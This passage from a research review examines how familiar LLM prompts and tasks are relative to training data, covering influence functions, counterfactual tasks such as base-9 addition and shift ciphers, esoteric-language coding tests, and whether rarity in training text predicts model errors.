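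In a further experiment, GPT-4o reworded the instructions, without changing the task, to contain n-grams that were either more or less common in the training data. OLMo 7B answered 36.4% of trivia questions correctly with the common wording and 29.8% with the rare wording. On GSM8K, all five models did better with the rare wording, but by at most 1.6 percentage points. Familiar wording can therefore help even when the task doesn't change, although each test used only one pair of prompts, and other differences between them may have affected the scores.

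Task-grams are hard to use on live prompts because they need a correct output for each input. Davydov and colleagues also object that the method still relies on surface overlap, which can make familiar content look new. Task-grams could also make a new task look familiar, as with the shopping list whose items change places. "Milk" and "bread" occur together in a vast number of documents, but hardly any of those documents compare the letters in the two words. Task-grams measure how often a corpus connects the subject of a question to the subject of its answer, and only indirectly whether the corpus contains the operation.

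### Tracing the documents behind an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead start from a model's answer and estimate which training documents made it more likely. The exact way to find out would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare the probability of the answer. That is far too expensive, so they use influence functions, which estimate the effect from gradients:

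influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the log-probability of the answer, and L for the loss on the document. The gradients ∇f and ∇L describe how f and L respond to small changes in the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for the loss curving more in some parameter directions than in others. For a model with billions of parameters, H is too large to compute, so the researchers approximate it. A positive score means that training on the document raised the probability of the answer.

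One study scored 5 million documents, totalling about 2.5 billion tokens, for two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points and simple equations.

A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too. The researchers found a clear correlation of this kind in three of the four combinations of model and maths task, but not for most pairs of factual questions. They also checked the 500 most influential documents for each question. These contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the maths questions, the answer appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The documents often explained the method instead. Pages or code showing how to calculate a slope were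 among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

The training page that helps with a slope question therefore seems to be one that works through the same procedure with other numbers. An n-gram search for the question would miss that page, and an embedding search might rank it below a page that happens to contain similar coordinates.

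The main objection is that 2.5 billion tokens is a small sample of the training data, so it may have missed the documents that mattered most for the maths questions. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained answers to individual steps, but the documents with those answers did not rank highly. The correlations also mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. This evidence answers the objection fairly well for these tasks. But the analysis leaves out fine-tuning, and it doesn't show what a model draws on for unfamiliar tasks, because the tasks tested are among the most common in school maths and the models could already do them at least 80% of the time.

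Influence scores could in principle show whether two prompts with no words in common involve the same procedure, which is likely if the same training documents influenced the model's answers to both. But scoring all of the training data for a single prompt takes about as much compute as pretraining, so the method is impractical for large numbers of prompts.

### Common words in rare tasks

An easier approach is to keep the words ordinary, make the task rarer and see whether the model still succeeds. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 kinds of task, including programming, chess and drawing. They call the changed versions counterfactual because each alters an assumption people normally make.

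The paper's simplest example is addition in an unusual number base. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, so addition carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 45 + 36 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9. The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy on two-digit sums. The last row comes from a separate check of whether the model understood the base, in which it had to give the number after a given one.

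| Base | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Reasoning step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Giving the next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 mostly understood base 9 but often failed to add in it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that equal difficulty across bases is hard to guarantee, since sums in base 9 tend to have more digits and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. But GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9, which is better explained by base 8 being common in computing than by a difference in difficulty. The worked examples also closed most of the gap, so a prompt can partly make up for a lack of similar examples in the training data.

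GPT-4's accuracy also fell on code. It correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when told that lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0. Even this variant has precedents, since many programming languages number lists from 1.

McCoy and colleagues also counted how often the rare tasks occur. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 2 turns "cat" into "ecv". The most common shifts in the web corpus C4 are 1, 3 and 13. Shift 3 is Caesar's cipher, and people on forums use shift 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on shift 13 and below 3% on each of the 22 less common shifts.

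Frequency did not fully explain accuracy, since GPT-4 did better with shifts 1 and 3 than with shift 13, which is by far the most common in C4. Accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. With shift 13, it was 51% when the decoded text was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable series of words. A common task can therefore still be hard if the answer is unusual.

Counting how often a task appears in the training corpus is probably the cleanest measure of task novelty, but it only works if the task produces recognisable text. Researchers can search for a cipher because its encoded text is distinctive, but they can't search in the same way for a task like comparing items by the letters they share.

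### What newer models changed

The performance gap between common and rare tasks shrank sharply with models trained to reason at length. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated five of their comparisons using OpenAI's o1-preview. It did almost equally well on the common and rare versions, scoring 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters.

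Scores this close to 100% can hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It was also better with shift 13 than with shift 12 when the decoded text was improbable. It used far more reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms, though its accuracy hardly changed. Extra reasoning tokens may be a more sensitive sign of an unfamiliar task than errors.

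Tests from 2025 and 2026 show similar gaps in smaller models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two models trained with reinforcement learning problems whose rules contradicted what they had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter one. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed the facts in database tables and asked the same questions. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy did not fall on single-cell lookups, but it fell by 10.1 percentage points at the next level of difficulty and by 18.9 on the hardest questions. The operations stayed the same, though, so the second test measures how well a model follows unfamiliar facts.

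*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest recent repeat of the number-base experiment. It tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts per problem. Every base-10 addition problem had at least one correct answer, but an average of 40% of base-7 multiplication problems had none. Part of the difference is that multiplication is harder than addition. But base-7 multiplication had the highest failure rate of the four combinations, so the unusual base probably contributed.

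Repeated attempts also separated two kinds of failure. The smallest model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt but 98% within 32 attempts, so it could do the task, though not reliably. It never succeeded at base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits.

Prompts can also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) has a model work out a strategy for a type of task and adds it to the instructions. This improved cipher decoding most for the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to wrap around from the end of the alphabet to the beginning.

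The 2023 scores therefore no longer describe what models can do. Two-digit sums and simple ciphers are not very informative tests of a good reasoning model now. On longer problems, models still seem to do better when the task is familiar, but most of the recent evidence comes from small or open models, and the gap could be much smaller in the strongest models.

### Tests meant to have no precedent

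Unlike counterfactual tasks, which stay close to common ones, some tests are designed to be as far from the training data as possible. The best known is ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. In its original form, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rules are meant to be new to the solver, but they are hard to keep that way because developers can train on published puzzles or on similar ones they generate.

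Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tried to solve this problem by using programming languages that model developers have little reason to train on. They wrote 80 programming problems and asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, invented mainly as jokes or puzzles. In Whitespace, for instance, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The models received the language's documentation, and in some tests they could also run their code and correct it up to five times. The table shows the best result from any model and method.

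| Language | Public GitHub projects tagged with it | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The problems were the same in every language, so the models had clearly learned suitable algorithms, but they lacked the ability to express these algorithms in an unfamiliar form. Showing the models three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, a much smaller effect than worked examples had on GPT-4's arithmetic.

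But rarity only partly explains the scores. Their inventors made these languages difficult on purpose, and a programmer who knows Python would struggle with them too. Among the five languages, the number of projects doesn't predict the score. Brainfuck has more than 20 times as many projects as Befunge-98 but a lower score, and Shakespeare, the rarest, has a higher score than Whitespace. A fairer test of novelty would use a newly invented language that is as easy as Python. The tasks also aren't entirely new, since 2,028 tagged projects contain a fair amount of Brainfuck.

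### Recombination or hidden novelty

These results support two interpretations of ordinary use. In the first, nearly all live prompts recombine familiar tasks, as the prompt about Dorota does. Most conversations fall into a few broad categories such as writing, practical advice and looking things up, and the work of Ruis and colleagues suggests that a model can apply a procedure to details it never trained on.

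On the second reading, the broad categories hide unfamiliar combinations. A label such as "decode a cipher" covers both shift 3, on which GPT-4 scored 76%, and shift 2, on which it scored 2%. A usage report could not show such a difference.

Both readings could be true, because a dataset can cover every basic operation without covering every combination of them. Suppose there are 100 basic operations, such as translating, sorting and shortening. They can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 combinations of three. A collection of 50,000 instructions, each with three operations, could include every operation and every pair, but at most 31% of the combinations of three. This example exaggerates the novelty of real prompts, because people ask for some combinations often and most never.

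It is also unclear how much a new combination lowers a model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues put two unrelated competition maths problems in the same prompt. On a single attempt, the eight models solved both problems in only 8.2% of pairs on average, but both answers had to fit within one limit of 10,240 tokens, which may account for many of the failures. Sharma and Chopra cite a clearer case in which leading models had to recognise convex functions built by nesting other functions. Their F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from about 1.0 with 2 levels of nesting to about 0.2 with 100. This suggests that long chains of familiar steps can be hard, but few everyday requests have close to 100 steps.

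A finer measurement could separate the two readings:

1. Have a model split each prompt into its operations, the things they act on, the constraints and the order of the steps.
2. Split the requests in the reference corpus in the same way.
3. Plot the share of prompts whose single parts, pairs and larger combinations occur in the corpus. This would be the equivalent of an n-novelty curve for tasks.
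4. For each missing combination, write a common task of similar length and difficulty, and compare the model's accuracy on the two.

If the curve stays high, most prompts have close precedents as tasks. If the curve drops but accuracy does not, the combinations are new but models handle them by recombining what they know. If both the curve and accuracy drop, there is a real problem that the broad categories don't show. The fourth step is the hardest, because difficulty and rarity were already hard to separate in the number-base and esoteric-language tests.

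People would also need to check the labels, especially for odd prompts such as the shopping list. The work could begin with a few thousand WildChat prompts and the 2 million prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct's post-training data, because prompts are much easier to split into operations than web pages. Leaving out the pretraining corpus would make the first curve overstate how many tasks are new.

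## Whether novelty scores predict model errors

A novelty score helps predict errors if a model does worse on inputs with higher scores when those inputs are no harder in other ways. Otherwise the score may only be identifying hard questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, however familiar they are. If 80% of the familiar questions are easy but only 30% of the new ones are, the model gets 82% of the familiar questions right and 62% of the new ones. Novelty then appears to lower accuracy by 20 points, although the whole gap comes from the larger share of hard questions among the new ones.

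Most of the evidence concerns how often a word, number or fact occurs in the training text. Models clearly make more errors on rare facts, and experiments that change the training text suggest that rarity causes some of these errors.

### Rare numbers and rare facts in early models

The effect looked very large in the models of 2022. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic problems to models trained on the Pile and counted how often each number in the problems appears in that text. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, solved 36% of multiplication problems after two worked examples. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth. For addition, which it mostly got right, the gap was 17 points. Even the rare numbers appeared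 millions of times, so none was new in the ordinary sense.

Common numbers are often easier to multiply by, though, and the most common probably include 1, 2 and 10. Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers. When GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the gap disappeared with eight examples in the prompt.

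*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) did more to separate rarity from difficulty. For each trivia question, the researchers counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them were most accurate on the rarest subjects. This shows that the rare questions were easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether their answers were easy to remember.

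The researchers then deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the web corpus C4, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions with few, most of which the model had already got wrong. The new model trained for 30% fewer steps, so part of the drop may reflect a slightly worse model overall. But because the questions were the same before and after, this is still much better evidence than a correlation.

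Kandpal and colleagues also ranked the trivia questions by their document counts in five open corpora, and the rank correlations between corpora were 0.87 to 0.97. An open corpus may therefore be a good guide to which facts are rare in a closed model's training data, even though it can't show whether the model trained on a particular page.

### Larger models, reasoning and search

Larger models have narrowed the gap but have not closed it. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about subjects in OLMo 2's training data to compare the most common subjects with those whose names occur exactly once. Guessing would get 25% of the questions right.

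| OLMo 2 model | Common subjects | Rare subjects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% | 32.9 |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% | 26.8 |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% | 24.0 |

Asking the models to reason step by step left a similar gap. Ye and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered over 80% of questions about its training data but under 44% of questions about later events. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because they kept only the later questions that all three models had repeatedly failed in an open-ended form.

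Exposure mattered much less in maths. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 80.2% of the GSM8K problems in its training data and 74.3% of the held-out ones, which should be about equally hard. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 90.1% and 87.6%. Both models did worse on another set of maths problems from their training data than on the held-out GSM8K problems, so difficulty affected accuracy more than exposure did.

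Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of model size and rarity together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.58 for climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 for preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, actually scored 0.90 and 0.43 on these topics.

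Naming ten real works on a topic is much harder when only 32 exist, so S measures difficulty as well as exposure. A test within topics avoids some of this problem. The references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Larger models therefore seem to recall rarer material.

*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) found that most models trained on the same data did about equally well on common facts but differed notably on rare ones. A model with a high average score can therefore still do poorly on unusual inputs.

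Search helps more directly, because the model no longer has to recall the fact from training. In Kandpal and colleagues' tests, adding three retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs to the prompt helped most on rare facts, although the search engine was slightly worse at finding rare subjects. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a smaller model with search substantially outperformed a larger one without it on short factual questions. A deployed assistant with search can therefore make few errors on a fact that is very rare in its training text.

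### Rare words with difficulty held nearly fixed

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) controlled for difficulty by checking that the training text contained enough information to solve each test item. It tested 16 small models trained on 10 or 100 million words. Each model had to give a higher probability to a sensible sentence, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat", than to the same sentence with "boat" in place of "cat".

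To check an item, the researchers replaced the tested word with the invented word "blick" and showed a much larger model one training sentence that used it. They kept the item only if the larger model could then choose the right sentence. The small models' accuracy still dropped by about 30 percentage points from common to rare words, so they had failed to learn from rare examples that were informative enough for the larger model. Adding retrieved text to the prompt improved their grasp of meaning but not of grammar. These models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about commercial assistants.

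### The same fact in less familiar wording

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* holds the fact fixed and changes only its form. The researchers took statements and question–answer pairs from four datasets and altered them in several ways:

- They added one to five typos.
- They inserted stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters.
- They rearranged the words to sound like Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
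- They negated the statements, which swaps true and false.
- They translated them into French and Spanish.

They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity and checked this choice against Dolma, the training corpus of the first OLMo models. For each version of a set of simple true and false statements, they calculated the average perplexity under OLMo 7B Instruct and the logarithm of the average number of times the statements' 6-grams occur in Dolma. The correlation was −0.69, so versions with rarer 6-grams tended to have higher perplexity. But this compares averages for just 12 versions of one dataset, so it doesn't show that perplexity tracks the counts equally well for single statements.

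The researchers then tested whether ten models still distinguished true statements from false ones. They trained two kinds of probe, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The linear probe separates the activations with a single straight boundary, and the non-linear probe is a small neural network. As a third method, the researchers asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

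With Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for the model's own answers. The researchers trained new probes on each altered version, so the decline can't be due to a probe that had learned only the original wording. The result also held for OLMo when they replaced perplexity with the 6-gram counts.

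The decline varied widely in strength. For the non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was steepest on MMLU, at −1.76. On the simple statements, it was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B but only −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B, so larger models were not reliably more robust. The paper calls these slopes standardised, but values below −1 can't be ordinary correlations, so the slopes can't be used to work out what share of the variation perplexity explains.

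Perplexity also failed to predict some important drops in AUC. Translation reduced the AUC more than the other changes did, but did not measurably raise perplexity. A topic's original perplexity also did not predict how much the AUC would fall when the wording was altered. The AUC fell sharply for questions on US history, which had fairly low perplexity, and fell less for electrical engineering, which had higher perplexity.

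This is good evidence that unfamiliar form can matter when the fact stays the same. But difficulty isn't completely fixed, since a typo in a name or number can remove information the reader needs. The probes also measure what one can read from a model's activations, not how often its answers are wrong. When the researchers kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had originally answered correctly, the AUC fell about as steeply as before.

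### Word frequencies and benchmark scores

A model can also do better on a test because its training corpus uses similar words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* measures this with the cross-entropy between the word frequencies of the test, Q, and those of the corpus, P:

cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Suppose a test consists of two equally common words. If each word makes up a quarter of one corpus, the test's cross-entropy against that corpus is 2 bits. If one word makes up half of a second corpus and the other makes up 1/32, the cross-entropy is (1 + 5)/2 = 3 bits. Both corpora contain every word in the test, but the first matches it better.

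Real corpora also contain nearly all the words used in tests. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, the training text contained about 99.9% of each test's vocabulary, so checking for missing words could not explain differences in accuracy. According to *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the 2,500 most frequent words in FineWeb-Edu account for 76% to 78% of the tokens in three well-known tests.

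The researchers trained models with 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters on C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. They also trained the smallest size on OpenWebText. For the largest models, the three corpora ranked in the same order by cross-entropy as by accuracy on each of the eight tests the researchers plotted.

Text quality alone doesn't explain the ranking. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu are more carefully filtered than C4 and may be better training data, but C4 produced higher accuracy on HellaSwag and PIQA, the two tests whose words it matched best.

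An experiment that varied the training data gives stronger evidence. The researchers ranked the documents in DCLM by how well their words matched seven target tests, then trained models on the best-matching 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, or on the whole corpus. Every model had 1.34 billion parameters and trained on 70 billion tokens. Average accuracy on the target tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit that cross-entropy fell, while accuracy on four other tests showed no consistent trend. In one comparison, accuracy was 4.1 points higher with the best-matching 20% of documents than with a random sample. The gain was still 3.4 points after the researchers removed documents that shared 13-grams with the tests, so copied questions explain only a small part of it.

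The selected documents may also resemble the tests in subject and style, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the words themselves. The measure fails on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. It compares whole corpora with whole tests, so it can help a developer choose training data but doesn't identify which questions a model will get wrong.

### How much of the error novelty explains

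Frequency explains a moderate share of the differences between topics. In Smith and colleagues' main analysis, model size accounted for 42.1% of the variation in average quality across combinations of model and topic, the number of works on the topic added 17.8%, and about 40% remained unexplained. The number of works also affects how hard the task is, so exposure alone probably accounts for less than 17.8%.

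The share of variation explained is lower for single answers, which depend on many other things. A rough calculation from the *LUMOS* results assumes that half the questions concern common subjects and half concern rare ones. Knowing a question's group then explains about 13% of the variation in whether the smallest model is right, and 9% for the largest. These figures overstate the share because the comparison leaves out subjects between the two extremes.

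The n-gram counts of trivia questions and Google queries were worse at predicting whether an answer was correct, with an AUC of about 0.6. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width and half the answers are right, the scores explain about 3% of the variation in correctness. In the LENS study, the loss rates for whole groups of prompts did not consistently follow the measured shift either.

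A developer can use novelty scores to choose topics that need more testing, especially when the model has to answer from memory, but a high score on one prompt is weak evidence that the answer will be wrong. No study seems to have measured how novelty relates to errors on a representative sample of real prompts while holding difficulty fixed, so the share of everyday errors that novelty causes is unknown.
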